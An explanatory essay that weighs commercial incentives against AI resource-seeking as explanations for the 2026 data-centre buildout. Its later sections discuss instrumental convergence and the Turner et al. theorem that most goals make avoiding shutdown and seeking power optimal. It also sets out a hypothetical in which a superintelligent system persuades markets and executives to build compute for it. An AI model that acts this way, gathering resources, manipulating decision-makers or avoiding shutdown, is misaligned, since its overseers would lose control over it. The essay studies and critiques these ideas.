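# Who is driving the data-centre buildout: human commercial incentives or AI systems seeking resources?

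## What is being built, and which explanations are on offer?

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use from a distance. Companies have run data centres for decades to host websites, store email and keep business records. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a few American technology companies have added data centres for artificial intelligence at a growing pace, and their bill for 2026 is more than $700 billion. Investors disagree about whether the companies will recoup that money. There is also a stranger argument about who or what is driving the spending: the companies and their customers, the AI systems that run inside the buildings, or a competition that no participant controls.

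Inside a data centre, racks of servers hold the chips that do the calculating. Around them are storage drives, the switches and cables that let thousands of chips work on one job, cooling equipment, and backup generators. The most sought-after chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed for video games. A GPU does many small multiplications at once, and these make up nearly all the calculation an AI model needs. Servers and their chips also account for most of the spending. S&P Global (2026) puts servers at about 60% of planned 2026 spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, with data centres and networking equipment making up the other 40%. At Microsoft, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), about 75% of the latest quarter's investment went on shorter-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier.

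Compute is the industry's word for the calculating capacity this hardware supplies. People in the industry often state it in units of electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (udn, 2026) reports that Oracle, a software company that has become a large cloud provider, expects to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years. One gigawatt would serve roughly 750,000 American homes.

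AI companies need compute both to make a model and to run it. A model is a long list of numbers, together with a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. In training, computers work through huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjust the numbers until the outputs are right often enough. This can keep many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per request, but every new request requires more. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that use of Bedrock, the service through which its customers run models, had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The same capacity can often be used for either training or inference. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told investors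 in its third-quarter release that it could move capacity between model training, its core business and new products.

A model on its own produces an answer and stops. An AI agent is a model run in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a tool such as a browser, a terminal or a cloud account, feeds the result back in, and repeats this until the task ends. Amazon's results list models, including GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, separately from kits for turning a model into an agent. One of these kits is a sandbox in which developers set rules for what the agent may do and access. The difference matters to the question of who buys data centres because an agent with a cloud account and permission to spend can place an order, whereas a model on its own can influence a purchase only through a person or a program that acts on its answer.

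### From the subscriber to the chip supplier

When a law firm pays for an AI assistant, somebody with authority over its budget signs up with an AI company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The AI company needs compute to serve the firm and to train its next model, and it rents much of it. Its executives sign a contract with a hyperscaler, an operator of very large data centres such as Amazon or Microsoft, or with one of the smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. In a Barron's article carried by Mint (2026), the finance professor Jessica Wachter describes the model providers as the hyperscalers' customers. Amazon names OpenAI among the companies that have recently signed new agreements with its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services.

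The cloud company's managers order chips (very often from Nvidia), buy or lease land, and contract with an electricity supplier, while local officials rule on zoning and permits. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-centre customers in its third quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of that, and AI cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses paid the rest.

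The chief executive and finance chief, who rank above the managers placing the orders, set the year's total spending and defend it to investors every quarter. The board gets involved when the company has to raise money. Meta's board approved a new class of non-voting shares in October 2026 and gave the cost of expanding infrastructure as one of its reasons. Five days after that announcement, Meta (2026) published a plan to pay for the investment with operating cash, debt, partnerships and new shares. Every contract in this chain is therefore between companies, or between a company and its customer, and someone with the authority to commit each party has agreed to it.

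Most of these companies, though, work in more than one link of the chain. Microsoft sells cloud capacity but also rents it from Nebius, under a contract worth nearly $20 billion that udn says runs into the 2030s. S&P Global notes that Alphabet is supplementing its own data centres with more expensive outside capacity because it cannot build fast enough. Meta trains its own models in its own data centres but has also signed with Amazon. The law firm could also have gone to Amazon and used an OpenAI or Anthropic model through Bedrock. In TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the market, calls the AI laboratories both partners and competitors of the cloud providers.

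The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have also signalled that they would buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Some of the money Meta pays for chips may therefore come from chipmakers. Much of the cloud business is not specific to AI. Synergy estimates, in the TelecomTV report, that customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of it on AI-specific services.

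### The size of the bill

The usual measure of the buildout is capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Published totals can be hard to compare because some include finance leases and others don't. Under a finance lease, a company uses an asset for most of its working life and pays in instalments, much like buying it on credit.

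Meta's figure in the table below comes from its own release. The other three come from press reports of the companies' results. Amazon's is from Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026), and Alphabet's is from udn. Microsoft's larger figure appears in both udn and CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. A weaker source, Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), describes the smaller figure as cash spending without finance leases.

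| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Leases | Company's plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | just over $77 billion | press report does not say | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | press report does not say | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | includes finance leases | $175 billion (July forecast) |
| Microsoft, cash only | $39.4 billion | leaves out finance leases | |
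| Meta | $34.9 billion | includes principal payments on finance leases | $135–145 billion |

Together the four spent a little over $200 billion in three months, whichever Microsoft figure one takes. The choice matters more for the trend. With finance leases, Microsoft's spending rose by about 30% on the year before; in cash without them, it rose by 103%. (The AktienCheck article prints $33.9 billion for Meta, a billion below the company's own number, although its total for the four companies works only with the higher one.)

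In the twelve months to September, Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, were $94.8 billion higher than in the previous twelve months, an increase the company attributes mainly to AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots and satellites, though AI data centres take the largest share. Not all of the extra spending adds capacity. Asianet Newsable links this year's increase in Amazon's plan to tight supplies of memory chips, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that higher memory and storage prices would increase her company's spending.

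Analysts' estimates of 2027 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle totalled more than $1 trillion when Barron's compiled them in the summer of 2026, in an article carried by Mint. The estimate for Alphabet alone had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion. In August, Colette Kress of Nvidia gave a higher figure of about $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, but Nvidia sells them chips and has an interest in a high forecast. Alphabet's finance chief told analysts to expect a significant increase but put off the details until the next set of results, and Meta was still working on its budget. Oracle, by contrast, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall the year after.

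Companies have already signed contracts that extend well beyond next year's budget. udn reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Portfolio puts Meta's future commitments at roughly $825 billion. A quarter's capital expenditure is therefore a late and somewhat noisy measure of what executives decided. Microsoft forecast $50 billion for the third quarter but spent almost $5 billion less. Its head of investor relations attributed the gap to outside suppliers delivering capacity late and said the plan had not changed.

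### Who or what is behind it?

The most familiar explanation is that people are building data centres to gain profit and market position. Executives order them because they expect customers to pay for AI, or because they fear what will happen to their companies if a rival serves those customers first. In this account, AI systems are a product and a tool.

Another explanation is that AI systems are at least partly steering the purchases. They might place orders, shape the advice that executives read, or persuade investors that the world needs more compute. This explanation relies on instrumental convergence, a thesis from the theory of AI risk that many different goals would give a capable system reason to gather the same resources.

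Competition may instead drive the spending, with no person or AI system directing it or choosing the total. In that case, each company builds because the others are building, and an executive who would prefer a slower pace cannot choose one without falling behind competitors.

Published statements that seem to say AI is steering the buildout are easy to find. *Data Centers Are Swallowing Up Our Human Resources*, an opinion piece published in Psychiatric Times in February 2026, opens by saying that humans now work for AI more than AI works for them, then describes data centres as greedy consumers of capital, labour, land, energy and water. TelecomTV's headline that AI "drives" the cloud sector's growth is milder and much more typical of the business press.

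Neither article claims that a machine has ordered anything. The Psychiatric Times piece uses numbers literally, such as the estimate that data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but its talk of greed is figurative. A few lines after the opening it says "We are investing heavily", and it later blames developers who withhold information from communities and officials who cut reviews short. TelecomTV attributes the trend in its headline to the increasing development and use of AI, which are the actions of engineers and customers.

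One way to tell the two kinds of sentence apart is to name the people involved and see whether the meaning changes. "AI needs more power" loses nothing when rewritten as "the companies that run AI models need more electricity to serve their customers and train new models". Most talk of AI's appetite, hunger or thirst is the same kind of shorthand, like saying that a growing city needs water.

Some people do make the literal claim, mainly in online discussion and often half-seriously. They suggest that a superintelligent system, if one existed, might want more data centres above almost anything else, and might find that the easiest way to get them was to convince markets and business leaders that they had to build. Some who repeat this add that they do not believe it and that ordinary greed explains the boom well enough. But the claim is different from the shorthand, and pointing out that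 people make the decisions does not refute it, because in this scenario executives still sign every order, but what they order follows from the system's aims.

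## What human incentives explain the spending?

An executive who orders chips normally bases the decision on a financial calculation. If those calculations made no sense, the idea that AI systems are steering the buildout would be somewhat more plausible, so it helps to work through one in full.

Suppose a cloud company pays $40 billion for servers, chips and networking equipment that work for five years and are then worth nothing. Its lenders and shareholders want a return of 10% a year, called the cost of capital, on whatever part of their money they have not yet got back. How much must the equipment earn each year, after electricity, staff, repairs and tax?

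Dividing $40 billion by five gives $8 billion, but this only returns the money and pays nothing for its use. The full answer comes from the formula for a level yearly payment, in which *r* is the cost of capital and *n* the number of years:

yearly net cash = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

At 10% over five years, the company needs about $10.6 billion a year. In the first year $4 billion of this pays the investors their 10%, and the other $6.6 billion cuts what the company owes them to $33.4 billion. The next year's 10% is therefore smaller, and the fifth payment clears the balance. (The sum assumes that the company pays for everything on the first day and collects its cash at the end of each year.)

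| Assumptions for $40 billion of equipment | Net cash needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five years, 7% cost of capital | $9.8 billion |
| Five years, 10% | $10.6 billion |
| Five years, 12% | $11.1 billion |
| Five years, 17.5% | $12.6 billion |
| Six years, 10% | $9.2 billion |
| Four years, 10% | $12.6 billion |
| Three years, 10% | $16.1 billion |
| Five years, 10%, but no income in the first year | $13.9 billion |

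Chip lifetime matters much more than a percentage point or two of interest. If better chips make a company's current ones worthless a year early, the company needs as much cash each year as if its cost of capital had risen from 10% to 17.5%. A late start is even worse, because the chips become outdated in a warehouse while the builders wait for a power connection.

An error about revenue does at least as much damage and is easier to make. If net cash comes to $8.4 billion a year, a fifth below target, the return drops from 10% to under 2%. If net cash is a fifth above target, the return rises to about 17.5%. Nobody knows what an hour of chip time will sell for in 2030, so two competent analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same order.

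Companies rarely publish the returns they expect, but Akamai, an American company that delivers web content and now also rents out computing, has done so. According to MarketBeat's *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), a machine-written summary, Akamai expects an after-tax internal rate of return of about 13% on the large contracts it signed this year, the biggest of which is a seven-year, $11.6 billion deal with Anthropic. The internal rate of return is the cost of capital at which a project breaks even, so a company that pays 10% for its capital would do reasonably well from such contracts, while one that pays 13% would gain nothing.

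### Building when the return is doubtful

A 13% return leaves little room for error, and many projects have no signed customer. Executives who build anyway tend to argue that building too little capacity would hurt them more than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on a July 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, since Alphabet could find other uses for spare equipment.

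Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, made a similar case in October 2026. He told investors that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). He also said that customers who already keep their data and software with Amazon run their AI there too, and that the AI work then uses more of Amazon's ordinary computing and storage. If Amazon turns away an AI customer for lack of chips, it may therefore lose the rest of that customer's business for years, whereas if it builds too much and leaves a data centre half empty, it can fill the space later or at lower prices and order less the next year.

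At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave equal weight to the risks of having too little compute and too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will produce. The company loses customers to competitors if it has too little and cannot pay its bills if it has too much. He said it plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which management thinks it has about a 90% chance of beating. He probably differs from Pichai because of their companies' finances. Alphabet takes in more than $120 billion a quarter and could survive a wasted year of building, while Anthropic might not.

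A shortage of compute has since proved expensive for Anthropic. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, renting compute at short notice took the company from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

These executives are each describing the risk to one company. With two companies side by side, it becomes clearer how both can end up spending more than either would like. Imagine that companies A and B share a market worth $20 billion to them over its lifetime, before the cost of any new buildings, and that each can spend $8 billion on expansion. If only one expands, the market grows to $23 billion and the company with the new capacity takes $21 billion of it. If both expand, the market grows to $28 billion and they split it evenly. After the cost of building, they are left with these amounts:

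| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A $10bn, B $10bn | A $2bn, B $13bn |
| **A builds** | A $13bn, B $2bn | A $6bn, B $6bn |

A does better by building whether B holds back ($13 billion against $10 billion) or builds ($6 billion against $2 billion). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with $6 billion each, although each would have had $10 billion if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

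To A's finance department, spending $8 billion looks like an excellent investment because it leaves A with $14 billion of business instead of $2 billion. An analyst who adds the two companies together sees them spend $16 billion to enlarge their market by $8 billion, which looks foolish. Both calculations are correct, but the analyst is comparing the buildout with a world in which nobody builds, which A cannot choose on its own.

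The outcome also depends on the price of expansion. Below $4 billion each, both companies are better off when both build, so there is no dilemma. Between $11 billion and $12 billion, each builds only if it expects the other to build. Above $12 billion, neither builds, whatever it expects the other to do. Higher borrowing costs raise the price of expansion, so if real companies are in this position, a large enough increase should stop some of them from building.

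Of these companies, Anthropic comes closest to being in this position. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two months later, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports, he was selling shares to pay for more compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei wants restraint mainly because he fears misuse, economic disruption and losing control of AI, which the table leaves out. He also wants slower progress in models, which is not quite the same as fewer data centres. But he would prefer that all the companies held back, and he builds because the others do not.

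The table fits Amazon less well. Jassy describes a welcome opportunity, and if AI enlarges the market as much as he expects, Amazon and its rivals are all better off building. A simpler reason for haste is that chips and power are scarce, so whatever one company reserves is unavailable to others. In its prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic warns that it competes for compute with much richer firms and might be unable to train competitive models if it cannot get enough.

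### What customers have ordered and paid for

Sales so far support the optimists. Sales at Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, grew by 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon reports that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. TelecomTV reports that Google's figure includes sales of its own AI chips to other data-centre operators, so it overstates the growth in rented computing. The whole sector's growth rate has risen for twelve quarters in a row.

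Customers have also signed contracts for much more than they have used so far. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, according to Wallstreetcn, or about three years of sales at its current rate. CoreWeave's backlog is $132.5 billion, or about nine years of sales, according to the AktienCheck article *KI-Anleihen* (2026). But CoreWeave lost $709 million in the quarter and owes about $47 billion.

Nebius has gone further and collected money in advance. On deals signed in the third quarter, customers' prepayments covered more than the full cost of the equipment Nebius must buy to serve them, up from 50–60% of the cost the quarter before (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Nebius plans to spend $40–45 billion in 2027, about the size of the worked example, and expects prepayments and loans against signed contracts to cover 75–85% of it. A customer who pays up front takes over much of the risk that the chips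 will stand idle, so it probably expects to need them.

The customers for many of the largest contracts are AI companies, whose ability to pay depends on sales they have not yet made. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left some figures blank, but Anthropic supplied most of them in amendments. By 10 November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments under agreements that do not fix an amount.

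Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly enough to make its near-term data-centre commitments manageable. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half and an annual pace of about $68 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, before the share sale. Serving paying customers is also profitable in itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partner fees. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

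The later years look much less secure. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, one and a half times what the company now earns. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years.

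Suppliers are helping to finance their customers' purchases. UA.News describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. Anthropic may also cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Orders that the seller has partly financed are weaker evidence of demand than orders a customer has prepaid with its own cash, and a backlog figure includes both.

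### Does the spending bend?

If executives are buying data centres for commercial reasons, their plans should change when orders, loans, share prices or supplies change. Supply shortages have held spending back, but they reveal little about motives, because a lack of power or chips would delay any buyer, whatever it wanted them for. Microsoft will get some of its delayed outside capacity only in the first half of 2027, udn reports, and its supplier Nebius has told shareholders of similar delays. In October, because electricity was late, Oracle sent the developer of a site in New Mexico a notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contract or postpone its duties.

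Customer orders are more informative about why companies are spending. Akamai's capital expenditure was $464 million in the third quarter. It plans to spend about $2.5 billion in the fourth, including about $1.7 billion on memory and other parts for its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic also has an option tied to a further $9 billion of business, which Akamai has left out of its 2028 revenue forecast because nobody has placed the order.

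Lenders changed their terms sharply in the autumn. AI companies' new debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Investors also began to separate strong borrowers from weak ones. Spreads, the extra interest that a borrower pays over a safe benchmark, rose by 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the three months to the start of December, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. They rose by 1.18 points for data-centre projects and 1.78 points for Oracle. The spread on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose by 5.57 points, which took their yield to about 17.5%.

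In the worked example, starting from a 10% cost of capital, an extra 0.15 points adds about $40 million to the $10.6 billion that the equipment must earn each year, and an extra 5.57 points adds $1.5 billion. If commercial incentives drive the spending, the four giants should hardly have reacted, but the weaker borrowers should have. CoreWeave says it will avoid further unsecured borrowing at these rates through 2027. It has turned instead to cheaper loans secured against Nvidia's chips, at an expected 7–7.5%, so its borrowing has changed more clearly than the amount it builds.

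Oracle's plans fit the commercial account better. Its debt is high relative to the cash it generates, and on 2 November it borrowed $10 billion at rates between 7% and 8.65%. udn reports that Oracle plans to fund its growth without outside money once its spending has passed the planned peak. A company with a limit on its borrowing behaves this way, although Oracle may simply expect to have finished building by then.

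Other companies have slowed or paused particular projects. In April 2025 Microsoft put a $1 billion plan for data centres in Ohio on hold and said it was slowing some other early-stage work. In 2026 lenders, including several large banks, became more cautious. The Chinese reporter 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, describes how CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, had to sell $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar while paying 7.875% interest. Some projects that need a 12% return were facing borrowing costs close to that. Even so, no major deal had collapsed by October. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor whom 董 quotes, said many companies were racing to get capacity running and treated the cost of finance as secondary.

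Shareholders have had less effect. Alphabet's shares fell by 7% in July, the day after it raised the top of its 2026 spending plan from $190 billion to $205 billion, and they fell again in October after its next results. Alphabet did not change this plan or the increase it expects for 2027. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 plan in July, mainly to cover more expensive memory chips, which suggests it is not very sensitive to price. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that Jassy told investors even the larger sum would not buy enough capacity for this year's demand.

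So spending does respond to pressure, but mostly at companies that depend on outside funding. It has changed very little at the largest companies. They may be confident of demand or afraid of losing it to each other, but their published plans would look much the same either way.

### Is it a bubble?

Many investors conclude from these plans that the companies are no longer weighing costs against returns. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a projection by an analyst at a London research firm that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after it has paid for property and equipment, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research expects many of the newer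 cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some of them to merge.

The spending shows real signs of a bubble, especially where suppliers finance their own customers, but a cash outflow by itself is poor evidence of irrationality. If the $40 billion of equipment in the earlier example earns exactly its 10% return, but the company's yearly purchases grow by 50% a year, the company will take in only about 46 cents for every dollar it spends for as long as that growth continues. In general, a company spends more cash than it takes in whenever its purchases grow faster than the return it earns on them. Amazon plans to spend 72% more in 2026 than it spent in 2025, so it would probably have a cash outflow even if every building paid off.

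This arithmetic isn't evidence that the spending will pay off, either. If each purchase earned a fifth less than planned, and so returned under 2%, the same company would take in about 37 cents per dollar instead of 46. During rapid growth, good and bad investments look similar from outside, and the difference becomes clear only when spending levels off.

Earlier infrastructure booms suggest that ordinary optimism and fear of missing out can lead people to overbuild on an enormous scale, without any influence from AI. American telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay cable for internet traffic that came later than they forecast, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. John Turner, a financial historian whom Mint cites, uses the term "useful bubble" for booms like this one and the railway investments of the 19th century, in which investors may lose money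 but society keeps the network.

The present boom is bigger than those earlier ones, though. Parekh puts peak investment at 2.2% of American output for the railways, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 3.6% for AI. The comparison also doesn't show whether this buildout will be profitable. Jessica Wachter, the finance professor whom Mint quotes, thought in August that the worries were overblown because people were clearly willing to pay for AI. Investors later sold off AI companies' debt, but they also bought into Anthropic's share sale. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company and its founders raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, when the Nasdaq index had fallen by over 11% since early October. Investors were still willing to back the buildout, but they had become more selective about which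 parts.

### Motives other than profit

Profit and market position usually justify the same investments, but not always. To remain one of a few suppliers, a company might accept years of poor returns on a project whose expected return has fallen below its cost of capital. If it wanted only profit, it would drop the project. Jassy seems to want both profit and market position. He expects six to eight leading AI models of similar quality within two or three years and wants businesses to buy them all through Amazon's Bedrock service. He has also told investors that the investment will permanently change the scale of Amazon.

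Some of the builders also believe that AI is about to transform the world, which can justify spending more. thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to rivals. Anyone who thinks that a lead in AI research will soon compound would pay far more for chips today than the chips could earn in rent. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. That share is consistent with the belief, but also with ordinary product development.

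Anthropic's founders are unusually free to act on such beliefs. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, against its shareholders' financial interests. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. They have also made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). They still have a financial incentive, since each was due to receive about $250 million from the share sale.

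Prestige surely plays some part, but it is hard to measure because executives seldom give it as a reason for building a data centre. National rivalry is easier to document. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI. A company has good reason to say this when it wants permits, electricity and favourable rules, so the statement is better evidence of what governments want to hear than of why OpenAI is building data centres.

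Governments may have their own uses for data centres. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, doubts that AI will ever recover its costs as a consumer product but thinks it well suited to surveillance, and suspects that governments would rescue the industry to protect their own power. He compares AI with the car, which many central Europeans disliked until the 1930s, and which political and industrial elites promoted with roads and tax incentives until it was almost impossible to live without one. He cites no government plan for a rescue, and businesses have bought far more AI since he wrote in March than his argument would suggest. But if a government did pay for the buildout, borrowing costs and share prices would constrain the spending much less.

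## What would make a purchase of compute AI-directed?

A cloud company buys chips because it expects to earn money from them or fears losing customers without them. An AI system has no shareholders or market share, so anyone who suspects that AI systems are steering the buildout has to explain why they would seek compute. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system might seek compute because it helps achieve many other goals, even if nobody built the system to value chips.

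### Why an AI system might seek compute

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You could not tell whether the builders made cars or computers there, but you would still guess that someone built it for a purpose, because pipes and power lines help with making almost anything.

By the same reasoning, if many goals call for the same means, you can expect a capable agent to seek them even if you don't know its goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", though Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that he was proposing patterns of behaviour, not instincts.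 The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some things, including resources, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Compute looks particularly useful as a means to many different goals. An AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, could try roughly twice as many approaches in a day with twice as many chips. A system that designs drugs or plans deliveries could use extra chips too, although chips are only a means to an end in each of these tasks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine turning the whole planet into computers to prove the hypothesis.

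For the argument to apply, a system has to pursue a goal over time and recognise that more compute would help. It also has to gain enough from the compute to justify getting it.

### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

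An agent at a fork in a corridor can turn left, towards one room, or right, towards three, and must stay forever in whichever room it enters. It has one of 24 possible goals, one for each way of assigning the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms. The highest-scoring room is on the left for 6 of these goals and on the right for 18, so turning right is optimal for three quarters of them, even though no goal includes points for having a choice of rooms.

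The main theorem extends this kind of counting to sets of long-run outcomes. It applies when swapping the labels of some states fits the smaller set inside the larger one, and the two sets share no states with the other outcomes that could be best for some goal. The same swap turns every goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So, however you score the states, at least as many rearrangements of the scores favour the larger set as favour the smaller. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent can reach several other lasting states, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

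The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. It covers environments with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe, and agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues have another result for agents that give more weight to near-term reward, but it needs symmetries that few environments have. "Most" also refers to a count that gives every rearrangement of the scores equal weight. Developers don't pick goals by shuffling scores, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

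Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

power of state *s* = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × average of (*V* − *R*)

Here *V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R* is the reward for already being in *s*, which it can no longer affect. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent can move at once to any of *n* states and stay there, its power is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). That is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each new option adds less than the one before, so an agent that has to pay for options would eventually stop buying them.

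Seeking power is also not always the best way for an agent to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn goals.

The theorem does not require any state to contain chips or money. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

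### Useful to have, but worth getting?

Many objections to instrumental convergence concern the drawbacks of acquiring resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to collect computer chips. Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the system's goals.

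Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals. He asks which kinds of option a rational system would choose from a menu of *n* options with a probability above 1 in *n*. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that offer more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bias towards keeping its desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

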